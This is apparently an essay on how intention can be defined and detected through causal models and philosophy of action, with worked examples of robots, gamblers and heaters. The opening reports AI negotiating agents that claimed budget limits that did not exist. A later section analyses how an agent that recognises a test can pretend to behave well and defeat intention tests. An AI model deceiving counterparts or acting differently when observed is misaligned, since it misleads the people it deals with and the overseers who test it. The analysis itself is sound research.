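In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. The buyer's instructions were to keep costs low, stay flexible and get access to the source code, and the seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents made extreme opening offers and claimed budget limits that did not exist, though nothing in their instructions suggested either tactic.

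The experiment does not test whether the buyer intended to deceive the seller. The buyer might have mentioned the false budget limit because it was a familiar phrase from negotiations in its training data. One could test this by telling the buyer that the seller already believes in the limit. If the buyer then stops mentioning the limit, this is evidence that it had been doing so to create that belief.

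Gervais and Nay say that their experiments cover only some aspects of autonomy under controlled conditions. They do not name the model or give the success rates in their account of the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay present this as another illustration of machine autonomy, but it is also a reason to want the experiments repeated independently.

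### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently because it knows someone is testing it, and it can fool the guaranteed-outcome test while giving up especially little utility. Suppose a robot secretly wants to wake the neighbour, which gives it a utility of 10, and doesn't care about the parcel. Driving on either road lowers its utility by 0.5. It takes the main road, which is worth 7.5 to it.

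| The test | Honest response | Pretending to be a delivery robot | Cost of pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main road would wake nobody | Side road, worth 0.5 | Main road, worth −0.5 | 1 |
| The neighbour will wake as if the robot had taken the main road | Stay, worth 8 | Main road, worth 7.5 | 0.5 |

If the tester prevents the outcome, as in the Intentional Agency Experiment, the robot loses a chance of waking the neighbour by deceiving the tester. When the tester guarantees the outcome, the robot gets what it wants anyway and gives up only the drive by pretending.

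This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem. If the robot expects to lose its job when the tester learns the truth, driving during the test is its best policy. The tester's model is wrong because it leaves out the tester's reaction, which is now one of the outcomes the robot is trying to bring about. Ward and colleagues say that their method requires the observer and the agent to share a model of the environment, and a robot that recognises the test no longer shares the tester's model.

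Hiding the test is difficult, because the robot's response is informative only if the robot knows about the guarantee. An observer could instead look for ordinary nights when the robot knew for some other reason that the neighbour would be awake. But those nights may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the robot's route, which reintroduces confounding.

### The same behaviour with opposite preferences

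Even unlimited observation of an honest agent would not reveal its intentions without an assumption about its rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann model an agent as a *reward function*, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always output the same policy.

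Each of these pairs fits the robot's behaviour:

- it wants to deliver the parcel and let the neighbour sleep, and it plans well;
- it wants the exact opposite, and it always chooses the worst policy for getting it;
- it wants nothing, and it follows a fixed routine;
- it wants only to perform, at each moment, the action that it in fact performs.

The odd pairs can't be ruled out as needlessly complicated, because they are simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Turning the sensible pair into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, and the last two pairs can be derived from the policy with hardly any extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible pair for human beings would probably be *more* complex than these, since it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why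 an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Interventions do not solve the problem, because a robot with the opposite preferences that always picks its worst option would respond to every possible test exactly as the ordinary robot does. This opposite robot loses 10 from each delivery and gains 1 from waking the neighbour. The main road is worth −8.2 to it, the side road −5.9 and staying 0, so it takes the main road. If a tester guarantees delivery in settings 7–9, the value of the side road falls to −8.9 and it switches to the side road, as the ordinary robot does.

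This perverse robot therefore intends to deliver the parcel under the behavioural definition, but it intends no outcome under the subjective definition, because staying was already better for it without any guarantee. The theorem excludes such a robot by assuming robust optimality, which no observation of its behaviour can establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They think people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

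In practice we have good reasons to reject the idea that the robot is perverse. Engineers build and train systems to succeed at tasks, and it would be hard to explain why a system reliably did what it judged worst. But these reasons depend on knowing how the robot was made, and they are weaker for the milder forms of irrationality that people and machines certainly have.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two researchers, points out that when rival theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one is used to predict. But someone who wanted to *help* the robot would have to know which pair was right, because the ordinary robot would welcome a faster van and the perverse one would be better off without it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result showing that, whatever a helper does, some reward function compatible with the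 observed behaviour makes that action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Dennett's stance and the structure of behaviour

Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing goals to it. Gervais and Nay argue that in practice we now have to take this stance towards AI systems, because nobody can predict their behaviour by tracing their internal mechanics. If we only need successful prediction, a behavioural definition of intention is enough, and the perverse robot is just the ordinary one described awkwardly.

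One objection is that a good prediction need not be an explanation. We can predict the position of the rock in the pipe perfectly by treating it as though it wanted to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* uses this example to criticise definitions based only on what a system actually does, and avoids the problem in its own definition by including what the system would do if things were different.

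In 2026 Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, proposed a behavioural account that uses neither goals nor interventions. They start from neuroscientists' models of intention and look for five statistical features in a record of an agent's actions and surroundings:

1. **Conflict.** The agent's surroundings leave its next action uncertain.
2. **Control.** The agent acts as it does despite cues that made this action less likely.
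3. **Memory.** Its past actions carry information about its next one.
4. **Endogeny.** No single event in its surroundings predicts its next action.
5. **Complexity.** Many events together do predict it, beyond what they reveal separately.

Each feature has a measure from information theory. The measure for control is log₂(P(a | e) / P(a)), where a is the action and e is the cue, and only negative values count. Suppose a commuter walks straight to work on 90% of days, but on only 45% of days when a banknote is on the pavement. If she passes a banknote and walks on, the value is log₂(0.45/0.9) = −1, which counts as one bit of resistance to distraction. An example of complexity is a robot that drives if it is raining or if it is market day, but not both. If each happens half the time, independently, neither fact alone helps to predict whether the robot drives, but together they determine it.

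No single feature is sufficient for intention. For example, someone who picks actions by throwing a die scores highly for conflict without intending any particular action. Pandžić and colleagues judge how intentional an action is by all five features, and they hope the account will apply equally to people, animals and machines. They have not yet tested it, but they predict that simple reflex agents will score low on most of the features and that agents that plan with a model of the world will score high.

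Some ordinary intentional actions would score badly. Alice waters her plants exactly when it isn't raining, so a single event predicts her watering perfectly, which counts against both conflict and endogeny. The delivery robot takes the main road every day, so its actions contain no uncertainty for memory or complexity to explain, and no cue ever makes the main road less likely. It satisfies only endogeny, and only trivially. A richer record might help in Alice's case, but the measures will never distinguish an agent that never wavers from a machine that can do only one thing. The measures also don't identify which outcome an agent intends, so they can't distinguish an intention to deliver the parcel from an intention to wake the neighbour.

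Pandžić and colleagues object that the goals found by *Discovering Agents* depend on which variables the observer chose to include. All the causal definitions depend on this choice. Pandžić and colleagues' own method also requires the observer to decide beforehand what counts as the agent's action and what as its surroundings, and they admit they have no general way to decide this.

The objection about explanation applies even when an observer knows how an agent would respond to every intervention. Suppose two delivery robots respond identically to every intervention, but one calculates expected utilities and the other looks up its response in a table an engineer wrote. The behavioural definition attributes the same intentions to both, which is right for predicting where they will drive. But "it took the main road because that would get the parcel there" explains the first robot's choice,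 whereas for the second it describes the engineer's reasons. *Discovering Agents* would treat the second robot and its engineer together as the agent, since she would have written a different table if the roads had been different.

Such a table would be enormous. Even with ten settings and two outcomes, there are 2²⁰ lists of guarantees, more than a million. If a robot responded sensibly to a large random sample of them, we would have good grounds to expect some kind of calculation inside it. But that expectation depends on what is practical to build, and opening up the robot could still prove it wrong.

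## Is an intention a cause of action, and does it belong in the causal model?

Desires and beliefs can be among the causes of an action, but we can use a causal model to identify the intention behind the action without including that intention as a variable. The definitions in the earlier sections do this by inferring the delivery robot's intention from its choice, beliefs and values, or from how it responds when an outcome is guaranteed. Anscombe thought it a mistake to look for an inner cause behind an intentional action. Donald Davidson (*Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) thought that without causes, nobody could say which of its reasons an agent had acted on.

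### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Suppose someone asks Alice why she is watering. "To make the plants grow" gives a reason for acting, so the question applies in Anscombe's sense and the watering is intentional. If someone asks why she is wetting the path, she might reply that she hadn't noticed she was, and then the question does not apply. It also does not apply to involuntary movements, such as a muscle's jerk as one falls asleep. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer and leaves the action intentional. In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien calls this approach strikingly social.

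Some answers to "Why?" do give causes. Someone who knocked a cup off the table because a noise startled her can name the cause without observing herself, but being startled was not her reason for knocking the cup over. Anscombe distinguishes such mental causes from motives and intentions. A man who kills someone in revenge for his brother's death has a motive that refers to the past, and Anscombe denies that a motive is a cause.

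She also argues that when we call an action intentional, we are describing it in the form we use to say that somebody did one thing in order to bring about another, not mentioning an extra feature that accompanies it. In a version of the poisoned-water story where the man does mean to kill the household, he moves his arm, works the pump, fills the cistern and poisons the household. Each later description gives an intention with which he did the earlier things. In a causal graph, these would be successive variables on a path from his decision, and the graph would need no further variable for his intention.

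Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, quotes a passage in which Anscombe adds that one can contradict the intention of doing P in order that Q not only by saying that Q won't happen, but also by saying that "it will happen whether you do P or not". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's guaranteed-outcome test likewise supposes that Q will happen either way. So someone who denies that intentions are causes can accept the idea behind the test, even though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it in terms of utilities.

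### Davidson's answer

In the early 1960s, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson's 1963 essay was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. He held that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and believes that this action is of that kind. He called this attitude and belief together a *primary reason* and claimed that it causes the action. *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* illustrates the first part of the theory with a man who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. We say that he turned on the light intentionally but did not alert the burglar intentionally, and the obvious difference is that he wanted only to turn on the light.

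Donald Davidson argued that reasons cause actions, because an agent can have many reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. He thought that only causation could account for the difference between that reason and the others, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains. His opponents had argued that causal claims depend on laws and induction, whereas we usually know why someone acted without relying on either. Davidson granted that explanations by reasons do not essentially involve laws, but held that they can still cite causes.

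His argument bears on the utilities in the causal definitions. Suppose that on a dry day Alice assigns a utility of 5 to her plants growing, 5 to pleasing a neighbour who likes to see people gardening, and −1 to the act of watering. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she intends both outcomes, as the donor did, because she would have reason to stay indoors only if both were guaranteed without watering.

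But perhaps Alice is only thinking of her plants today, and although she would be glad to please the neighbour, that plays no part in her decision. If so, she will stay indoors when she learns that the plants will grow anyway, even though the assigned utilities still favour going out, since pleasing the neighbour is worth more than the effort. To describe her correctly, we have to lower the value of pleasing the neighbour or give up the assumption that she maximises expected utility. The utilities must therefore measure how much each outcome motivates her, which may differ from how much she would welcome it.

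This doesn't settle the dispute in Davidson's favour. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that his side has to say some reasons are motivationally stronger than others to explain why an agent acts on one reason and not another. The other side can say the same without treating reasons as causes. A utility that measures what moves Alice is close to a measure of motivational strength, so either side can use it.

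### The nephew who kills his uncle by accident

The best-known difficulty for Davidson's theory is a story from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A nephew on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs him over. He wants his uncle dead and believes the trip will achieve this, which makes him agitated. The agitation causes the accident, and the accident kills the uncle. A suitable reason has caused the result he wanted, yet he did not kill his uncle intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

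A defender of the theory can require the reason to cause the action "in the right way", but it is hard to say what that way is. In 1963 Davidson looked forward to stating sufficient conditions for intentional action. Ten years later, he concluded that nobody could define the freedom to act without using the notion of intention. The same problem arises even for a single hand movement in his example of a climber who is so upset by the thought of letting go of the rope that he lets go by accident.

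Under the causal definitions, the nephew drove with the intention of killing his uncle, since he would have stayed at home if the death had been certain anyway. Losing control of the car was not a choice, so he did not do it with any intention. He also did not intentionally cause the death under Ward and colleagues' definition, because his own model did not connect the accident with the death.

That answer is right, but we get it only if the model represents how the uncle dies. Suppose the model has just two variables, whether the nephew drives and whether his uncle dies, and the nephew expects driving to lead to the death in eight settings out of ten. He drives and his uncle dies, as in those eight settings, so the definition would count the death as intentional. To avoid this, the modeller must add a variable for the accident, which requires already knowing that the accident matters.

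More detail doesn't always help, because the agent may foresee an odd route to success. Suppose that in setting 9 the delivery robot crashes on the main road and a passer-by carries the parcel to the customer. If the robot knows this could happen, its expected utility is still 8.2, and compared with staying, it intentionally causes delivery in all nine settings, including the one with the crash. If it doesn't know, it expects delivery only in settings 1–8, so it values the main road at 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 and intentionally causes delivery only in those eight. The definition therefore excludes unforeseen luck but treats foreseen luck as part of the robot's plan.

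The climber's case is harder still. Suppose he does decide to let go, and the decision unnerves him so much that his hand slips before he can carry it out. His companion's fall is intentional in a model that goes straight from the decision to its consequences. Adding variables for his nerves and his grip would help if he had not foreseen the slip, but a climber who knew how nervous he was would still count as dropping his companion intentionally.

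The definitions therefore exclude some deviant causal chains by taking the agent's beliefs into account, and avoid the rest by applying to choices rather than bodily movements. They leave open whether the movement carried out the choice, which must be established separately. This gap is small for a robot whose wheels reliably move as programmed.

Compagno sets deviant chains aside in a footnote. He argues that we understand actions through regular connections between means and ends, and that a statistical model fitted to freak cases would predict ordinary behaviour less well. This is reasonable for a scientist studying thousands of actions, but a court trying the nephew has to judge a single case.

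### Going against an inclination

Part of an agent's state of mind can be useful as a variable even if its intention isn't one. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), include the choice that an agent is about to make. Their example is a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing. These two conditions determine which machine a gambler feels like playing, though the gamblers don't know it. The casino does know, and its machines adjust the chance of winning accordingly:

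| Gambler | Lights | Drawn to | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine, M1 or M2. The law requires a rate of at least 30%, so inspectors recruit gamblers and send them to machines at random. M1 then pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time, and so does M2. The casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win at half the required rate.

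The inspectors measured the interventional probabilities P(win | do(M1)) and P(win | do(M2)) and found that both are 0.30, so a gambler who knew only these would have no reason to prefer either machine. But a gambler who always plays the machine they are *not* drawn to wins 45% of the time. The gambler's inclination is informative because it shares causes with the payoff, and the gambler can use it without knowing what those causes are.

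Bareinboim and colleagues therefore recommend a different comparison. Let X be the machine the gambler is drawn to and Y_a the result if they play machine a. A gambler drawn to x should choose the a that maximises

E(Y_a | X = x),

the average result that people drawn to x would get from playing a. One can estimate this by interrupting gamblers just before they play, noting which machine they were about to choose, and only then assigning one at random.

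In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the inclination had about 150 fewer wins than it would have had by always playing the better machine. Random guessing would do equally badly, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of plays. An algorithm that used the inclination fell about 11 wins short, and one that also started with the records of ordinary gamblers fell about 1 win short. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions.

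The machine with the higher win rate can even differ between the two kinds of data. In a second casino, ordinary gamblers win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, but in a randomised trial the win rates are 35% on M1 and 37.5% on M2. The best policy is again to go against one's inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

These examples are a problem for any definition of intention that ranks actions by P(G | do(a)) alone. In the first casino, the Intentional Agency Experiment would count both machines as equally good ways to win. It could not distinguish a gambler who understood the trick and went against her inclination from one who followed hers. Ward and colleagues' definition can distinguish them if the model includes the inclination among the variables the gambler observes. "Play the machine I'm not drawn to" is then one of her policies, and it is three times as likely to win as following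 her inclination.

The inclination is different from the intention with which she plays, because she may feel drawn to M1 but play M2, intending to win throughout.

### Intentional interventions

Compagno and Zennaro object to representing intentions as variables at all. In their example, the weather and a heater both affect a room's temperature, but neither affects the other. Over four recorded days, the heater was on for the three cold days and off on the warm one, and the room was always warm. The causal graph implies that the heater and the weather are independent, yet in the records each predicts the other perfectly.

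They reject three ways of fitting an agent into the model:

- **A background variable.** One could give the heater a three-quarters chance of being on, to match the frequency of cold weather. But it would then be off on a quarter of the cold days, so the room would be cold on 3/16 of all days.
- **An ordinary variable for the intention**, which responds to the temperature and controls the heater. Since the heater also affects the temperature, this creates a loop, which these models forbid.
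- **Separate variables for different times.** The agent could respond to an earlier temperature, which removes the loop, but the investigator then needs repeated measurements.

Their alternative is an *intentional intervention*, written do⋆(H⋆ = f(t)) for the heater. It has two steps:

1. Copy the causal model. The original represents what would have happened without the agent and the copy represents what did happen. Both have the same background conditions.
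2. In the copy, replace the heater's equation with a rule f, which sets the heater according to the temperature t *in the original*.

The result is a *structural final model*, where "final" refers to ends, as in Aristotle's final causes. It resembles the twin models that represent counterfactuals, except that the investigator observes the world with the intervention and has to imagine the one without it. The goal must be something that the agent's action can affect.

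Suppose that the rule is to have the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold, and off if it would be warm.

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Room without the agent | Heater as the agent sets it | Room as observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Off | Warm | Off | Warm |
| Warm | On | Warm | Off | Warm |
| Cold | Off | Cold | On | Warm |
| Cold | On | Warm | Off | **Cold** |

If the heater stays off unless someone turns it on, only the first and third rows can occur, and they match the records. But in Compagno and Zennaro's simulation, a coin toss determines what the heater would have done without the agent, so all four rows are equally likely. In the last row, the heater would have been on and warmed the room, so the rule turns it off and the room gets cold. Anyone who wanted a warm room would have left the heater alone, but f can't express this because it depends only on the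 temperature and not also on what the heater would have done.

### Detecting agents and discovering their aims

When an agent follows this rule, the weather and the heater setting are no longer independent in the records, because the weather affects how warm the room would have been, which determines how the agent sets the heater. Compagno and Zennaro simulated 10,000 cases, and a statistical test detected the dependence despite the rule's mistakes. They prove that an agent can be detected this way when it controls one of several causes of a common effect and responds to that effect.

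But an unexpected dependence may only mean that the graph is wrong. Before inferring an agent, an investigator needs good reason to think that the weather has no other influence on the heater. A thermostat would produce the same records. Compagno accepts that a final model could describe the room's warmth as the thermostat's intended effect, and says that researchers must decide independently what counts as an action.

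The lack of any dependence doesn't rule out an agent either. Someone who set the heater at random would change only how often it was on, and someone who set it exactly as it would have been anyway wouldn't change even that.

Finding out what an agent wants requires a different experiment. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, so Compagno and Zennaro fix each effect in turn and check whether the smoking changes. Their simulated agent smokes whenever the pleasure would exceed a threshold, which happens in about 60% of cases under the model's equations. Removing the damage doesn't change how often the agent smokes, but it stops smoking altogether when the pleasure is removed.

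The experimenter has to consider every effect that might be the real aim. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, discusses the hypothesis that people play sport to get fit. They might instead want to lose weight, which makes them fit, or to live longer, which results from being fit, or to win medals, which is a separate effect of playing. One could test the last possibility by barring a random group of athletes from competitions and seeing whether they still train. Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge that checking every combination of effects soon becomes impractical.

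A change in behaviour also doesn't show whether the agent wants the effect or wants to avoid it. A smoker might limit herself to five cigarettes a day for the sake of her lungs. She would smoke more if cigarettes became harmless, so her smoking responds to the damage, but she doesn't smoke in order to damage her lungs. The definition of an intentional intervention allows only one goal, so it can't yet represent someone balancing two, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can. Under their definition, she intends to keep the damage low when the alternative is smoking more, and she doesn't intend the damage when the alternative is quitting.

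### What the agent has to know

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal graph, that the background variables are independent, and that the background conditions stay the same while the agent acts. The last assumption rules out, for example, the sun coming out after the agent notices the cold but before it turns on the heater.

Requiring true beliefs excludes many ordinary intentions. Compagno says that if he performed magical rites to stay healthy, nobody could observe his intention, because the rites would have no effect. That seems wrong, because if he performed them only when he was about to fall ill, the pattern would appear in the records. Under the method, this pattern still wouldn't count as an intention, because an agent can aim only at effects that its action can really have.

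The comparison with a world without the agent is also a limitation. It explains why the delivery robot goes out, since the parcel would not otherwise arrive. It doesn't explain why the robot takes the main road rather than the side road, because the rule compares each route only with the robot doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reference set lets the modeller ask either question.

### Does the argument against variables succeed?

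Compagno gives two reasons for denying that intentions are causes. First, a cause can't depend on its effects, but people smoke because of the pleasure that smoking produces. Second, a cause produces all its effects alike, but a smoker intends only some of the effects of smoking.

These are good reasons to deny that the *pleasure* causes the smoking, but Davidson never claimed that it did. For him the cause is the desire for pleasure together with the belief that smoking will provide it, and both exist before the smoker lights the cigarette. Pleasure differs from lung damage in that the smoker desires the pleasure, and this distinction doesn't require a cause that produces only some of its effects.

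The same reply shows how to model the heater without a loop. We can add a variable for how warm the agent expects the room to be if the heater stays off. This forecast depends on the weather, and the heater depends on the forecast, so the model reproduces all four days of records without an arrow from the actual temperature back to the heater. Ward and colleagues' models avoid loops similarly, because the agent chooses a policy by working out its consequences beforehand, and no arrow runs from the agent's utility back to its decision. Compagno and Zennaro's objection therefore applies only to a variable that responds to the effect itself, not to one that represents what the agent expects.

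A structural final model still has the advantage of keeping the house separate from the person living in it. The same causal graph can describe a tenant who likes warm rooms, a tenant who wants to save money and an empty house. But to predict what would happen if a tenant's desires changed, we need a variable for them. Suppose a campaign persuades the tenant to put up with colder rooms. The heater then stays off on days when it would have been on, although the weather and the forecast are the same. If a cause is something we can change to change something else, the desire was a cause of the heater being on, as Davidson thought. This explanation doesn't require another variable for the intention to warm the room.

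## Can these definitions capture plans and commitments?

The causal definitions can identify what an agent's plan is for, but they don't explain what it means for the agent to have settled on it, or when the agent should keep to it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) makes settling on a plan central to his account. He starts with intentions for the future and works back to intentional action, which is where Anscombe started.

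### Intentions as parts of plans

People often decide in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive. They then use the decision to coordinate their other activities. According to Bratman, an intention is typically part of such a plan. A runner who intends to be at the track by 9 a.m. will work out how to get there and avoid other plans that would make her late.

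Intentions therefore have to fit together in a way that desires do not. Bratman might want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper, knowing he can't do both. That isn't irrational, but *intending* both would be. He calls intentions *strongly consistent* if the agent could carry them all out in one overall plan, assuming its beliefs are true.

An intention also has to resist reconsideration, or nobody could rely on it. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot, Bobby, that goes out for beer, turns back when someone asks it to clean, and abandons the cleaning when someone else wants snow cleared from a car, so it never finishes anything. After an update, Bobby keeps its commitments but leaves each one to the last minute, so it doesn't get to the shop in time when a bridge is open. A third version schedules its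 tasks but can't reschedule them, so there is no dinner when cleaning takes up the hour set aside for shopping. An agent therefore needs to keep its intentions through most interruptions but be able to revise them when something important changes.

The delivery robot shows why beliefs and utilities may not be enough to capture plans and commitments. Suppose two main roads are identical, each worth 8.2. One robot has settled on the old road for tomorrow and another on the new one. Their beliefs and utilities are the same, so they have the same epistemic state in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, yet they intend different things. We can use the definition to tell them apart only once we specify which action each takes. Cases like this support Bratman's view that intentions are distinctive states of mind and not combinations of desires and beliefs.

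### Two games that cannot both be won

Bratman's best-known argument is about a player guiding a "missile" towards a target in a difficult video game. The player doubts he will hit it, but he does, through skill and in the way he was trying to. Bratman thinks he hits it intentionally. In a second version, the player is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2, but missing the second doesn't make hitting the first any less intentional.

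Finally, suppose that the games are linked. If both targets are about to be hit at the same moment, the machines shut down, so the player can't hit both, and he knows this. Hitting either target earns a reward. He decides that playing both games is worth the risk of a shutdown, and he hits target 1. Bratman then argues as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. Suppose that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. Then he intended to hit target 1.
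3. His attitude to target 2 was exactly the same, so he also intended to hit target 2.
4. He knew that he couldn't hit both, so his intentions were not strongly consistent, and he was irrational.
5. But he wasn't irrational, because trying both games was a sensible way to pursue the reward.

Bratman rejects the supposition in step 2. He holds that the player did not intend to hit either target, although he tried to hit both. The player may instead have intended to *try* to hit each target, or to hit one of the two.

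The player aims at each target with a different hand, and he stops aiming at target 1 because he sees that he has hit it. This is a reason to say that he hit target 1 intentionally, and not just *one of the targets*. The weaker description would be plausible if he had fired a single shot at two targets standing close together.

We can model the case with ten equally likely settings. The player's aim is good enough for target 1 alone in settings 1–3, target 2 alone in settings 4–6, both targets in setting 7, and neither in settings 8–10. A win is worth 10, and each game costs 1 to play.

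| | Neither game | Game 1 only | Game 2 only | Both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning game 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Probability of winning game 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Probability of winning either | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility | 0 | 3 | 3 | **4** |

The best-action inequality seems to support Bratman, but only by accident, and entirely because of setting 7, where the machines shut down. Playing both games is the best way to win one or the other, but not the best way to win either game individually, so the Intentional Agency Experiment stops in round one for each. If neither shot would hit in setting 7, the two probabilities of 0.4 would fall to 0.3. Playing both would then be tied for best for each game, and the player would satisfy the inequality for both wins. Yet winning both would still be impossible, which is all that matters to Bratman's argument.

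The guaranteed-outcome test, which here compares playing both games with not playing, gives the opposite answer. If the player were guaranteed to win game 1 whenever he would have won it by playing, not playing would be worth 3, which is less than the 4 that playing both is worth. The same holds for game 2. If both results were guaranteed, not playing would be worth 6. The two wins therefore form a minimal set, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he intends to win each game. Adding a variable for the prize doesn't help, because the wins still count as means to it.

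### One concept or two?

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for two things. This is easier to see in Ward and colleagues' version of the test, which considers each setting separately. Compared with not playing, the player intentionally causes a win at game 1 in settings 1–3 and a win at game 2 in settings 4–6, but he never intentionally causes both in the same setting. This result is consistent, and it is very close to what Bratman says about which target the player *hits intentionally*. Bratman also says in a footnote that he is not discussing acting with a further intention, which is what Ward and colleagues set out to define.

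An aim explains an action, whereas a settled plan is one the agent treats as fixed when planning other things. The player aims at each target, but he hasn't settled on hitting target 1, so he would be foolish to promise a friend the trophy for that game.

Some philosophers deny this distinction. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, sets out their reasons: trying to do something implies intending it, or having a goal is the same as intending it. On this view, the player has both intentions, so the rule that rational intentions must be jointly achievable is wrong. Núñez offers a weaker rule that they could accept. Someone who intends one end should not also intend a second if they believe that *intending* the second would prevent the first. The player obeys this rule, because aiming at target 2 still leaves him a 0.3 chance of hitting target 1.

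Suppose instead that target 1 is so easy that he always hits it. If he aimed at both targets, he would never win game 2, because every good shot at target 2 would shut down the machines. Núñez's rule forbids aiming at both in this case, though an agent that maximises expected utility wouldn't do so anyway. For a single choice, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition already implies something like the weaker rule, since an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes its action rules out.

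*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the plan-state view, on which intending is a state of having settled on something, though it describes that view as overwhelmingly predominant in philosophy. It proposes that someone acting with an intention to do something is either doing it intentionally or performing a kind of failed version of it, and that the two cases share no state of intention.

Bratman and the causal definitions mostly agree about side effects. A marathon runner knows that she will wear down her sneakers, but Bratman says she doesn't intend to, because she doesn't look for ways to wear them down or check their condition to guide her running. The causal definitions give the same answer, because she would still run if the sneakers were guaranteed to wear down anyway. But if they are a family heirloom and she notices the damage as she runs, Bratman thinks she may well wear them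 down intentionally, even though she doesn't intend to. He suggests that our interest in holding people responsible affects which actions we call intentional, but should not affect what we say people intend. A defender of the causal definitions could therefore agree with most people that the chairman harms the environment intentionally, without saying that he intends to harm it.

The definitions are less close to Bratman's account on means. A skilled basketball player knows that his jump shot requires stopping on his left foot, but Bratman says he need not intend to stop on it, because people plan at a level of detail suited to their skills. If a causal model includes a variable for stopping on the left foot, the definitions imply that the player intends to do so, by the same reasoning that showed that the coffee robot intends to get the beans. To avoid this result, whoever builds the model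 would have to leave out the details that the player no longer thinks about.

### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), tried to capture persistence in formal logic. They build intention out of simpler notions, mainly belief, goals and time. An agent has a *persistent goal* that something be the case if:

- it has the goal that this will eventually be true, and believes that it isn't true yet; and
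- it will not drop the goal until it believes either that it has been achieved or that it never will be.

An agent intends to perform an action if it has a persistent goal of first believing that it is about to perform the action and then immediately performing it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. A nephew who runs over his uncle by accident has not carried out an intention to do so, because he did not believe he was about to.

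The condition for dropping a goal avoids a mistake known in artificial intelligence as the Little Nell problem. Dudley sees Nell tied to a railway track and intends to save her. He infers that she will be saved, concludes that his help is unnecessary, and drops the intention. Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps its goal until it believes that Nell *has been* saved. The guaranteed-outcome test avoids the mistake differently, by checking whether Dudley would still have a reason to act if Nell were going to be saved *even if he did something else*.

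Under the strict definition, an agent cannot give up a persistent goal while it believes it can still achieve it. The delivery robot stayed at home when the main road was useless and the side road had a toll, even though it believed it could still make the delivery. By this definition, it never had a persistent goal of delivery. Cohen and Levesque also describe intentions that an agent holds relative to other beliefs and goals and can drop when those change. The robot's goal could be relative to the belief that the trip is worth the cost. This makes the account much more realistic, but the robot's degree of commitment then depends on how many such conditions we allow.

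Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat belief, desire and intention (BDI) as equally basic. This lets a designer choose when an agent drops an intention. An agent with *blind* commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible, and an *open-minded* agent can drop it when it no longer has the goal. Causal definitions don't allow this choice because they derive intention from the agent's utilities or behaviour.

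Cohen and Levesque also want their agents to be able to foresee side effects without intending them, and persistence makes this possible. Suppose the delivery robot is sure that taking the main road will wake the neighbour. If it learns on the way that she is on holiday, it won't look for another way to wake her, so waking her was not a persistent goal. The Intentional Agency Experiment relies on the same response.

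This works only if the agent can come to believe that the goal and the side effect may occur separately. Otherwise, it would never have occasion to drop one and keep the other. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a logic of intention should not require an agent that intends one thing to intend everything equivalent to it, whether the equivalence is necessary or merely believed by the agent. The paper's logic is *hyperintensional*, meaning it can distinguish between things that are true in exactly the same circumstances.

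We can make many of these distinctions with a causal model, without a special logic. The explosion and the passengers' deaths may occur together in every setting the bomber considers possible, but they are different variables, so we can fix one without fixing the other.

### Must an agent expect to succeed?

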